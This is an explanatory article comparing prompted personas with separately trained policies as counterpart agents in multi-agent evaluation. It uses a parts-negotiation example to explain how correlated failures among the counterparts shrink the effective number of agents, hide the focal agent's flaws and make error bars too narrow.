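# Many small trained policies or one model with many personas: correlated failure in multi-agent evaluation

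## What are the two ways to fill a test with many agents?

A multi-agent evaluation tests an AI agent by placing it among other agents. Researchers use these evaluations for systems that have to trade, bargain, play or work with others, because the results of these systems depend on what the others do as well as on their own skill. Recruiting people to fill the other roles is slow and expensive, so evaluators often build artificial counterparts. The two main ways to do this are to write many character descriptions for one large language model or to train many smaller models separately. The choice matters because 20 counterparts may provide far less evidence than their number suggests if they all fail in the same situations, since the agent is then tested against the same weakness 20 times.

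Suppose a company has built an agent that buys machine parts, negotiating the price by text message, and wants to test it against 20 sellers before release. Each seller has a private floor price, say $80, and the buying agent has a private ceiling, say $100. Any price in between leaves both sides better off than no deal. The agent does well if it closes near $80 and poorly if it closes near $100. It fails if it pays more than its ceiling or walks away from a seller who would have settled.

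Each seller follows a policy, a rule that turns what the seller has observed into its next action. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy more exactly as a mapping from observations to a probability distribution over actions, so a seller may accept an offer on one occasion and refuse the same offer on another. Here, the observations are the offers and messages so far, and the actions are to accept, to walk away, or to propose a new price with a message.

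Most of the policies that matter here are neural networks. A network's response to any input depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A language model has billions of them. A base model is a network that has completed the expensive first stage of training on a large body of text. Developers derive more specialised versions from it.

### One model, 20 persona prompts

The first way is to have one capable language model play every seller, with its weights unchanged. The evaluator writes 20 persona prompts, each telling the model which character to adopt. One seller is a retired dealer in no hurry, another needs cash by Friday, and a third distrusts everyone and answers in three words. The evaluator then opens a separate conversation for each seller. When the buying agent makes an offer to the seller who needs cash, the model receives that seller's persona, the facts about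 the part and the conversation so far, and generates a reply. The same weights generate the distrustful seller's reply from that seller's own persona and conversation.

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) uses about the simplest form of this method, adding the persona text to the end of the benchmark's default prompt for a simulated customer. The personas change how the customer communicates, starting from four traits (terseness, scepticism, frustration and ambiguity), while the customer's goal and private facts stay fixed. *Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that writes personas from one short description of a setting, such as the clients of food delivery apps in London. A language model places each of 25 people along a few axes, such as budget and dietary preference, and then expands each placement into a full character. For sellers, the axes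 might be urgency and toughness.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) was a real market with agents of this kind. Claude, Anthropic's language model, interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell and how they wanted to bargain, and their answers shaped a custom prompt for each person's agent. In the run that counted, all 69 agents used the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, and they struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The prompts changed how the agents talked, and one haggled throughout as an exasperated cowboy. Yet instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold, or on its price once Anthropic adjusted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. The choice of model mattered more. Across four parallel runs, two of which gave some participants a smaller model, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more for the same item than sellers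 with the smaller model.

That was a one-week pilot among colleagues, in a market that nobody had tried to make adversarial, so it doesn't show how much a prompt can change a negotiator's behavior. Some personas clearly make hard opponents. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort reached a deal with a strictly unyielding seller in only 6.64% of negotiations, while a much smaller buyer trained for the task did so in 40.04%. Still, the cowboy is a useful warning that different wording doesn't prove two sellers are distinct policies. They count as distinct only if they differ in what they do and in where they fail.

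### 20 trained policies

The second way is to change the weights by training each seller separately, often with reinforcement learning. The seller's network bargains many times and receives a numerical reward for each result, and training adjusts its weights to favour the actions that led to higher rewards.

The sellers can differ in their training data, reward, random seed or starting weights. For example, one might train on used-car haggling and another on wholesale contracts, or one might be rewarded for profit margin and another for a quick sale. The random seed is a number that fixes the chance events in training, often including the initial weights. The starting weights can also differ if the sellers come from different base models. When training ends, the evaluator freezes the weights, and each seller bargains from its own network without needing a character description.

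In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) built a population like this for Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players share a kitchen. They trained 32 partners, varying only the random seed, and saved each one at three points: before training, at half of its final reward, and at the end of training. This produced 96 partners at three levels of skill from 32 training runs. The different seeds were meant to produce different habits. For example, two cooks who meet head-on can get past each other in two equally good ways, and separate training runs may settle on different ones.

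Other methods do more to increase variety. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) gave each partner its own random addition to the reward, so that each learned with a different bias.

A network trained only to play Overcooked can't haggle in English, so a trained seller has to be built on a language model. Because training 20 very large models is rarely practical, this approach usually uses smaller ones. For instance, *MIMESIS* (2026) tests agents against several released user simulators, which are language models of roughly seven or eight billion weights each, trained to play the human side of a conversation.

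### The options in between

Many populations fall between these two, and the useful way to order them is by how much their members have in common.

| The 20 sellers | What they share | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| One model with 20 persona prompts | All the weights | The prompt |
| 20 adapters on one base model | The base model's weights | A small set of added weights |
| Models from several developers | No weights, but probably much training text | Weights and training methods |
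| Programs that one language model wrote | Their author | The code |
| 20 separately trained policies | The task, often the training method, sometimes the base model | Data, reward, seed or starting weights |

An adapter is a small set of extra trained weights on top of a frozen base model. The usual kind comes from *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation. In the notation of *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026), policy $i$ replaces a weight matrix $W$ of the base model with

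$$W + \frac{\alpha}{R}\,B^{(i)}A^{(i)}.$$

All the policies share $W$, which never changes. Each policy $i$ has its own matrices $B^{(i)}$ and $A^{(i)}$, $R$ is the smaller dimension of each, and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. Adapters are small because $R$ is small. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With $R = 16$, the two added matrices together hold about 131,000, under 1% as many. In *PopuLoRA* (2026) the base model takes up tens of gigabytes and each adapter tens of megabytes.

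Twenty sellers that run on adapters could be counted as 20 models or as one model with 20 corrections. Adapters allow a clean comparison because the same base model can supply both kinds of population. *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared five adapters that differed only by seed with the unmodified base model under five style instructions.

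Using models from several developers avoids shared weights and needs no training. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) runs a round-robin tournament in which every model bargains with every other as both buyer and seller. This exposes effects that testing against a single opponent would hide, such as which models tend to draw their opponents into deals that lose the opponents money. Models from different developers may still make the same mistakes, and Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that changing providers is not enough by itself to prevent this.

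A policy can also be a short program. Hennes and colleagues gave a language model the rules of a game and a description of the opponents' strategies, and had it write the policy as readable code. For example, a seller might be a 40-line program that lowers its price by 3% each round until it reaches its minimum. No language model runs during play, so the programs have no weights to share, but if the same model wrote them all, they could all fail in a situation it overlooked.

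Programs also let the evaluator know exactly what the counterpart is doing. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *TERMS-Bench* that when a negotiation test uses another language model as the opponent, nobody can tell whether a poor result comes from the agent or from a quirk of the opponent. Their counterparts run on a fixed program, which draws a floor or ceiling price, a level of urgency and a stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive), and makes every decision about price. The accompanying messages never alter those decisions. The six families of counterpart differ in how strongly they react to the agent's recent moves and in how much their wording reveals their real position. One family is noisy and another plays hardball.

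### Who plays whom

In the example, the buying agent is the focal agent, whose quality the test is meant to measure, and the 20 sellers are the test population. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) uses this division in a suite of more than 250 test scenarios, and *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model agents in a public contest. In Melting Pot, focal agents may practise in the physical environment as much as they like but never meet the test population before the test. Partners kept back this way are called held-out partners. Some scenarios put a few strangers among a majority of focal agents, and others put the focal agents among a majority of strangers, where they have to learn the local customs.

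The reason for holding partners back is that agents trained together adapt to each other's habits. Self-play pairs an agent with copies of itself, and cross-play pairs it with agents made separately. Ni and colleagues write $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$ for the expected score when policy $\pi^1$ takes the first role and $\pi^2$ the second. If two separate training runs, $A$ and $B$, each produce a pair of policies, the self-play score of the first run is $J(\pi_A^1, \pi_A^2)$. The cross-play score swaps the partners,

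$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[J(\pi_A^1, \pi_B^2) + J(\pi_B^1, \pi_A^2)\right],$$

and averages the result over many such pairs of runs.

A toy game from the same paper shows how far apart the two scores can be. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob a letter from A to D. Bob guesses the number, and the pair gains a point if he is right and loses one if he is wrong. One pair learns the code 1-A, 2-B, 3-C, 4-D, and another learns 1-A, 2-C, 3-B, 4-D. Each pair scores a perfect 1 per round in self-play. If the first Bob plays with the second Alice and keeps to his old code, he is right about 1 and 4 and wrong about 2 and 3, so the pair averages 0 even though neither player has become less skilful. A buying agent that had only bargained with copies of itself could fail in the same way, for instance by learning that "final offer" always comes before one more concession.

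The score also depends on who is in the population and how the evaluator combines the results. Hennes and colleagues tested agents at repeated rock-paper-scissors against 43 hand-written bots, ranging from one that always plays rock to past competition winners. A language model with 27 billion weights had an average return of 193.2 and lost by 67.2 in its worst matchup. One set of code policies averaged 159.8 but lost by only 37.7 at worst. Which ranks higher therefore depends on whether the evaluator uses the average or the worst case, and removing a few bots could change either figure. One precaution is to repeat the test with different partners. *MIMESIS* had agents practise with a purpose-trained user simulator instead of GPT-5.5, then scored them under nine different user models, and the scores rose under all nine.

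### The dispute

With prompting, an evaluator can have 20 fluent sellers the same day. Because each seller runs on a large model, it can handle questions and complaints that no one planned for, such as a question about delivery dates or a complaint about a scratched casing. A small trained network may have no sensible answer to either.

Researchers who work on prompted personas acknowledge this weakness. Paglieri and colleagues found that simply asking a model for diverse personas typically produces ones clustered around stereotypes, and *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* describes simulated users as inheriting the "cooperative and homogeneous" behaviour of the models underneath. Both treat the problem as fixable with better prompts, and use an automated search to improve the program that writes the personas.

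The argument for separate training is that a prompt may not be able to change some of a model's faults. Suppose the large model tends to believe any buyer who mentions a cheaper quote from a rival. The retired dealer and the seller who needs cash may then both give way to the same bluff, along with most of the other 18, and a buying agent that bluffs will appear to be an excellent negotiator. Sellers trained separately ought to have different weaknesses, but separate training does not guarantee this either. In simulated walking and running tasks, Hedayatian and colleagues found that policies trained independently from different seeds converged on the same behaviour.

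So choosing between the two ways requires finding out three things. The first is how correlated the failures are within each kind of population. Researchers can express this as an effective number of agents, which here means the number of independent sellers that would give the company as much information as its 20 do. The second is how a given amount of correlation affects a test's result. The third is how much computing and work each way takes.

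## How is it measured whether agents fail together?

The measurement starts with a table that has a row for each case and a column for each agent, with a 1 for failure and a 0 for success. For the 20 sellers, the company could write 100 bargaining situations, each a fixed series of messages from a buyer, and test every seller on all of them. A seller fails a case if it makes a concession it had no reason to make, for instance by cutting its price because the buyer invented a cheaper quote. The messages have to be fixed because a live negotiation would go differently with each seller, making it unclear whether two sellers had faced the same case.

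### The phi coefficient

Suppose sellers A and B each fail 20 of the 100 cases, and 12 of these are the same cases.

| | B fails | B succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fails | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| A succeeds | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

If the two sellers' failures were unrelated, B would fail about a fifth of the 20 cases that A fails, which is 4. The phi coefficient turns the surplus of joint failures into a single number. Writing $n_{11}$ for the cases both fail, $n_{00}$ for the cases neither fails, and $n_{10}$ and $n_{01}$ for the cases only one fails,

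$$\phi = \frac{n_{11}n_{00} - n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{(n_{11}+n_{10})(n_{01}+n_{00})(n_{11}+n_{01})(n_{10}+n_{00})}} = \frac{12 \times 72 - 8 \times 8}{\sqrt{20 \times 80 \times 20 \times 80}} = 0.5.$$

Phi is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation applied to ones and zeros. It is 0 when joint failures are as common as chance predicts, 1 when the two agents fail exactly the same cases, and negative when they tend to fail different ones.

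The share of cases on which two agents get the same result is easier to compute, but it mostly reflects how often each agent succeeds. Two independent agents that each succeed 90% of the time will match on 82% of cases (both succeed on 81% and both fail on 1%), while two that each succeed half the time will match on 50%. Phi is 0 for both pairs. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, chose phi over Cohen's kappa, a common alternative, for a panel of language models that judge text, arguing that kappa mixes up how often the judges err with how far their errors depend on each other.

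Phi can mislead in two ways. If one agent fails 10% of cases and another fails 40%, phi can't exceed 0.41, even when the second fails every case that the first does. So a low phi between a strong agent and a weak one doesn't show that they have different weaknesses. Pooling different kinds of cases can also hide how much phi varies between them. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) reports a phi of 0.98 between a "skeptic" persona and an "advocate" persona on one dataset, 0.29 on another, and 0.52 when all six datasets are pooled.

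### From phi to an effective number of agents

The company has 190 pairs of sellers and wants one number. Let $X_i$ be 1 if seller $i$ fails a case and 0 if it succeeds. Assume that all $n$ sellers have the same failure rate $p$, so that each $X_i$ has variance $\sigma^2 = p(1-p)$, and that every pair has the same correlation $\rho$. The share of sellers that fail the case is the average of the $X_i$. Its variance adds up $n$ individual variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances, each equal to $\rho\sigma^2$:

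$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{X}) = \frac{1}{n^2}\left[n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + (n-1)\rho\right].$$

For $m$ independent sellers the variance would be $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal and solving for $m$ gives the effective number of agents,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

The formula comes from survey statistics, where Leslie Kish used it in the 1960s for a similar problem. A pollster learns less from ten people in one household than from ten people in different households.

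$n_{\text{eff}}$ also can never exceed $1/\rho$, however many agents the evaluator adds. Since $\rho$ is at most 1, $n\rho$ is at most $1 + (n-1)\rho$, and dividing both sides by $\rho(1 + (n-1)\rho)$ gives the bound.

| Correlation $\rho$ | $n_{\text{eff}}$ for 20 agents | $n_{\text{eff}}$ for 100 agents | Ceiling $1/\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.33 |
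| 0.05 | 10.3 | 16.8 | 20 |

At a correlation of 0.8, another 80 sellers add almost no information. Even a correlation of 0.05 cuts the information from a population of 20 by about half.

The formula needs correlations between failures, but researchers sometimes use correlations between answers instead. Hirsch, Raab and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs*, asked five language models whether each of about 63,500 Linux packages was relevant to cryptography. The number of "yes" votes per package varied 3.1 times as much as it would have with independent voters, so they calculated that the five models had an effective number of 1.6. But some packages really are relevant and most are not, so models that answer correctly also agree. Five models that made no mistakes would always vote the same way and have an effective number of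 1.

### When the correlations are unequal

In a real population, some pairs of agents have a higher phi than others. The formula still works with the mean phi in place of $\rho$, as long as the agents have similar failure rates and the evaluator takes a plain average across them. But the mean can hide a cluster of agents that tend to fail together. If 10 of the 20 sellers have a phi of 0.8 with one another and every other pair has a phi of 0, the mean over all 190 pairs is 0.19, which gives an effective number of 4.3.

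Kohli also uses a version based on eigenvalues,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\lambda_{\max}},$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the $n \times n$ matrix of phi values, with ones on the diagonal. If each seller's record contributes one unit of variation, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the number of units that one shared pattern of failure can account for. In the example it is $1 + 9 \times 0.8 = 8.2$, and the effective number falls to 2.4. When all pairs have the same correlation, $\lambda_{\max}$ equals $1 + (n-1)\rho$ and the two versions agree. Otherwise the eigenvalue version can only be lower, and a wide gap suggests a cluster. In Kohli's panel of nine models the two figures were 2.18 and 2.16, so no cluster stood out.

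A third formula in use, the participation ratio, can give a much more flattering answer. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, write it as

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{q}},$$

where $\bar{q}$ is the mean of the squared correlations. Squaring shrinks a correlation of 0.3 to 0.09, so 20 agents count as 7.4 instead of 3.0. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, keep the two apart because they answer different questions. The participation ratio describes in how many directions a population varies, whereas the version with $\rho$ is the more direct guide to how well a vote will do. The gap is large in practice: Li and colleagues' 32 judges were worth about 2 votes on the usual formula and between 4.2 and 6.5 on a measure built from the participation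 ratio. A company that averages a buying agent's results over 20 sellers needs the version with $\rho$, and a published effective number means little without its formula.

### Whether the failures are the same failure

Phi is calculated from whether each seller failed, regardless of how. Suppose that when a buyer bluffs, seller A drops to its minimum price and seller B walks away from a good deal. This counts as a joint failure, but a buying agent that had learned to exploit A would gain nothing from B.

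*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both answer wrongly. On a question with four options, two models that picked at random among the wrong ones would agree a third of the time. Excluding questions that either model answers correctly removes most of the effect of accuracy. The rate should be reported with phi, because it doesn't measure how common joint errors are. For example, two models that err together on only 2 questions in 1,000, and choose the same option both times, have a rate of 100%.

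*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), a measure that accounts for both accuracy and which wrong answers the models give. It also uses the probabilities that each model assigns to the options. Comparing only top choices would miss the similarity between a model that leans 51 to 49 towards accepting an offer and one that leans 51 to 49 towards refusing it.

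Let $D$ be the set of questions, $O(x)$ the options for question $x$, and $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ the probabilities that the two models give to option $o$. The observed agreement is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each drew at random from its own probabilities:

$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\;\sum_{o \in O(x)} p_1(o)\,p_2(o).$$

The expected agreement imagines two independent models of the same accuracy. Each puts its average probability for the correct option, $\bar{p}_1$ or $\bar{p}_2$, on the correct option of every question and spreads the rest evenly:

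$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar{p}_1\bar{p}_2 + (1-\bar{p}_1)(1-\bar{p}_2)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{1}{|O(x)|-1}.$$

CAPA is the excess as a share of the largest possible excess,

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

If two models each give the correct option an average probability of 0.7 on four-option questions, their expected agreement is $0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52$. If the observed agreement is 0.64, CAPA is $0.12/0.48 = 0.25$. A value of 0 means the models agree only as often as independent models of the same accuracy would. This form of the measure needs a list of options, so it suits a seller's choice among accepting, walking away and a few set counter-offers better than it suits free text.

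CAPA can be 0 even for two exact copies of a model. Suppose both copies put 0.7 on the correct option and 0.1 on each of the three wrong ones, on every question. Their observed agreement is 0.52, which is also the agreement expected by chance. A score of 0 is correct here because the copies draw their answers independently and no question is harder than any other. Copies that draw their answers separately fail together more often than chance only when the probability of failure varies from one case to the next.

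### Shared difficulty

Forty years ago, engineers worked out the consequences of that variation for programs written by people. To make critical software more reliable, several teams can each write the same program separately, and the computer then takes a majority vote of the programs' outputs. This can greatly improve reliability if the programs fail independently. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), a NASA report, showed why using separate teams does not ensure independent failures.

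They let $\theta(x)$ be the proportion of all the programmers who might have been hired whose program would fail on input $x$. One program picked at random fails on a random input with probability $E[\theta]$, the average of $\theta$ over inputs. Two programs picked separately both fail on a given input with probability $\theta(x)^2$, so over all inputs

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

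Independence would give $(E[\theta])^2$ alone. The excess is the variance of $\theta$, and it vanishes only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose half the cases have a failure rate of 0.02 and the other half 0.38. The average is 0.20, so independence predicts that two agents would both fail on 4% of cases, but they both fail on $(0.02^2 + 0.38^2)/2 = 7.2\%$. Dividing the excess of 0.0324 by $p(1-p) = 0.16$ gives a correlation of 0.20. Twenty agents built in complete isolation from one another would then be equivalent to 4.1 agents with uncorrelated failures, and adding more agents would never raise that number to 5.

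The additional agents would still be worth having, because in this example a majority vote of three agents fails on 16% of cases, compared with 20% for one agent alone. If the agents failed independently, the vote would fail on 10%.

The same ratio, the variance of per-case accuracy divided by $p(1-p)$, appears in Yu and colleagues' study of repeated answers from one language model. So $\theta$ can describe programmers, training runs or repeated samples from a single network. But "difficulty" here always means difficulty for a particular population. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) points out that programmers with the same training, programming language or reference books tend to misread a specification in the same way. Such a misreading raises $\theta$ on the inputs it affects, and the model can't distinguish those inputs from ones that are hard in themselves.

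### Correlation conditional on difficulty

An evaluator choosing between two kinds of seller wants to separate shared faults from shared difficulty, because separate training might remove a shared fault but can't make a hard case easy. The usual tool is the correlation conditional on difficulty, meaning the correlation among cases of equal difficulty. In the example above, it is 0 within each half, although the overall correlation is 0.20. Suppose instead that two sellers with those failure rates share a weakness for bluffs and fail together on 25% of the hard cases, where independence would give 14%. Their phi is 0.53 overall and still 0.45 within the hard half, so most of their correlation doesn't come from the split between easy and hard cases.

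All of this assumes that somebody knows which cases are hard. Kohli used disagreement among people as the measure of difficulty. Each item in his datasets had labels from 100 human annotators, and he sorted the items into three groups by how much the annotators disagreed. He then shuffled each judge's errors among the items within each group, which preserves any correlation due to human-judged difficulty and removes the rest. Shuffling reduced the mean phi from 0.391 to 0.060, so on this test difficulty explains only a small part of the correlation. Three groups are coarse, but the conclusion also held with finer groups in a related test, which measured how far the panel's accuracy fell short of what independent judges would achieve. Difficulty explained 7% of that shortfall with three groups and still only 13.5% with ten.

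Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, inferred question difficulty from the models' own answers and got nearly the opposite result. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats the chance of a correct answer as depending on the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty, and estimates both from the same answers. With 72 language models and 14,042 questions, allowing for difficulty shrank the correlations substantially and turned some slightly negative.

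Another of their experiments shows how that can happen. They trained 40 random forests, models that each combine many decision trees, to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. When they analysed the forests by themselves, the conditional correlation almost disappeared, because any person whom most of the forests misjudged counted as a hard case. It reappeared as they added other types of model, including 25 artificial ones that erred at random. Jo and colleagues also prove that *any* pattern of joint failure looks independent under a detailed enough account of difficulty. A conditional correlation of 0 may therefore mean that the agents share no faults, or that all of them share the same ones. If all 20 sellers believe the invented quote, the bluff will count as a hard case in an analysis based on their own failures.

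*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports both high and near-zero error correlations in one dataset of rough numerical estimates. Across questions, the errors of teammates running on the same model had a correlation of about 0.91 for the typical model. Subtracting the average error on each question reduced the correlation to between -0.01 and 0.03.

The choice of yardstick matters because people and models only partly struggle with the same cases. In a set of English word puzzles, *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models agreed with each other about which puzzles were hard more than any of them agreed with human solvers. For example, 83% of people found the word "loll", but the models missed it 98% of the time. *The Shared Word* (2026), on Dutch puzzles, found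 that models generally did better on items that people solved, yet GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 items that people failed in all three attempts. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), models tended to do worse on the types of question where people did better, with a rank correlation of -0.64 across 19 types. That figure is probably extreme, because the questions were designed to make models fail.

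Jo and colleagues advise choosing the baseline on theoretical grounds and checking whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable ones. For sellers that stand in for people, the human baseline is better, because a bluff that no experienced dealer would believe is not a hard case, however many of the sellers believe it. A company that only wants to compare prompted sellers with trained ones can more simply put both populations through the same 100 cases and compare their phi values at similar failure rates, since any difficulty in the cases themselves is present for both.

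### The Vendi Score, for tasks without right answers

Often there is no failure to record. One seller may open high and concede slowly while another opens low and never moves, and both may bargain well. The evaluator may just want to know how many different styles the population contains. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) adapts measures of species diversity from ecology to answer this. For $n$ agents, the score ranges from 1 (all alike) to $n$ (all different).

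The evaluator first chooses a measure of similarity between agents, on which every agent has a similarity of 1 with itself, and puts the values in an $n \times n$ matrix $K$. (The measure must also be positive semidefinite, a technical condition which ensures that no eigenvalue is negative.) The eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ of $K/n$ add up to 1, so one can treat them as shares and take their entropy. The score is the exponential of that entropy:

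$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right).$$

Take three sellers, and let similarity be the share of the 100 cases on which two sellers take the same action. A and B match on 80 cases, and C never matches either of them:

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of $K$ are 1.8 and 0.2 from the pair A and B, and 1 from C. Dividing by 3 gives 0.600, 0.067 and 0.333. The entropy of these values is 0.853, so the score is $e^{0.853} = 2.35$, which means the three sellers are equivalent to about 2.35 different ones. If A and B were identical, the score would be 1.89, which is below 2 because two of the three sellers would share one style.

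The score depends on how similarity is measured. *VendiRL* (2025) applies it to behaviours that agents learn through reinforcement learning. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) covers the more common practice of comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network produces from a text or an image. If an evaluator computed the score from embeddings of the sellers' messages, the exasperated cowboy from Anthropic's market would probably appear highly distinctive, even if he charged the same prices as everyone else.

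Differing behaviour and uncorrelated failure are separate properties, and neither guarantees the other, even when similarity is measured well. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured both in teams of up to 30 copies of one model. On maths problems with free-form answers, when the copies revised their work without seeing each other's answers, the effective number of different answers kept growing with team size and approached 6. The effective number calculated from whether each answer was right or wrong soon levelled off, because the copies were failing the same problems with different wrong numbers.

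A population can also score well on diversity because some of its members are bad at the task. The training objective that Hedayatian and colleagues started from sometimes rewarded a policy for getting worse if that made it more different from the others. They found that this pushed policies into degenerate behaviour, from which the policies rarely recovered, and removed the incentive.

Conversely, agents can act almost alike without failing together. Suppose two sellers, A and B, take the same action on 96 of the 100 cases. On the other four, A makes a mistake on two and B on the remaining two. Their Vendi Score is 1.10 out of a possible 2, which makes them look like near-copies, but they never fail on the same case and their phi is -0.02.

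## What does an evaluation get wrong when its agents are near-copies?

When the agents in a test population are near-copies, an evaluator can misjudge whether the focal agent has a flaw, how well it would do with strangers, and where it ranks among other agents.

### Missed flaws

Suppose the buying agent sometimes pays more than its ceiling when a seller quotes delivery separately. Each seller has a 10% chance of exposing this flaw during the test. If the 20 sellers are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is $0.9^{20}$, or 12%.

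Now suppose the sellers are partly alike. With probability $c$ the whole group behaves as one agent, so that either every seller exposes the flaw or none does. Otherwise the sellers behave independently. The correlation between any two sellers is then $c$, and the chance that $n$ sellers all miss the flaw is

$$P(\text{miss}) = 0.9c + (1-c)\,0.9^n.$$

| Correlation $c$ | 20 sellers miss the flaw | 100 sellers miss the flaw |
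|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | less than 0.01% |
| 0.3 | 36% | 27% |
| 0.8 | 74% | 72% |

Increasing the number of sellers from 20 to 100 almost eliminates the risk if they are independent, but only reduces it from 36% to 27% if their correlation is 0.3. Adding more sellers would not reduce it below 27%.

Other patterns with the same correlation can be worse. Suppose that no seller in the population could expose 73% of the agent's possible flaws, and that each seller has a 37% chance of exposing any of the rest. The average chance is still 10% and the correlation between sellers is still 0.3, but the group now misses 73% of flaws instead of 36%. We should expect this pattern when sellers share a blind spot, for instance if none of them ever quotes delivery separately. So the correlation alone doesn't determine the risk of missing a flaw. Neither does the effective number of agents, which describes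 how precisely a group estimates an average.

### Error bars that are too narrow

Near-copies also make an average look more precise than it is. Say the company wants to know how much the buying agent saves on a typical part, and averages its savings over the 20 sellers. The usual standard error divides the standard deviation of the 20 results by $\sqrt{20}$. If the results from any two sellers have a correlation of $\rho$, this goes wrong twice. The variance of the average is $1 + 19\rho$ times what it would be with independent sellers. The 20 results also lie closer together than results from independent sellers would, which shrinks their expected variance by a factor of $1 - \rho$. To correct for both, the company would have to multiply the width of its error bar by about

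$$\sqrt{\frac{1+19\rho}{1-\rho}},$$

which is 3.1 at a correlation of 0.3 and 9 at 0.8. Without the correction, an interval that the company labels "95%" would contain the true average about half the time in the first case and less than a fifth of the time in the second. Running more negotiations with the same sellers wouldn't help, because the sellers would bring the same shared quirks to every one.

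The standard remedy is to treat each correlated group as one observation. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran 3,950 six-player games and calculated their intervals over games instead of players, because players in the same game react to the same history. The equivalent for the sellers would be to count base models instead of personas. But if a single model plays all 20 sellers, there is only one observation, so the company can't calculate an error bar that allows for a change of model.

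Published benchmark scores have this problem. τ-Bench tests customer service agents on tasks such as changing an order or returning a delivery, with a language model playing the customer. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent, changed only the model that played the customer, and ran all 115 retail tasks three times with each customer model.

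| Model playing the customer | Agent's success rate | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% | 3.3 points |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% | 1.2 points |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% | 1.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% | 3.5 points |

An evaluator who used only GPT-4o as the customer would have reported 67.8% with a small error, and more runs would not have revealed that another customer could raise the score by 8 points. The spread was smallest when GPT-4o played both sides. Seshadri and colleagues suggest that similar models on the two sides may produce more stable results. Three runs are too few to be confident of this, but if they are right, a stable score could be a sign that the customer is too similar to the agent. They also caution that newer models may have seen the benchmark's tasks in training, which could explain some of the higher scores.

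The same study also tested the agent with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, using a subset of 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. A task's level was set by how many times the agent had succeeded at it in five runs with GPT-4o as the customer, from zero to five, so the agent's success rate with the simulated customer averages 50% on this subset by construction. Its success rate with American participants was 45.2%, which looks close to that average.

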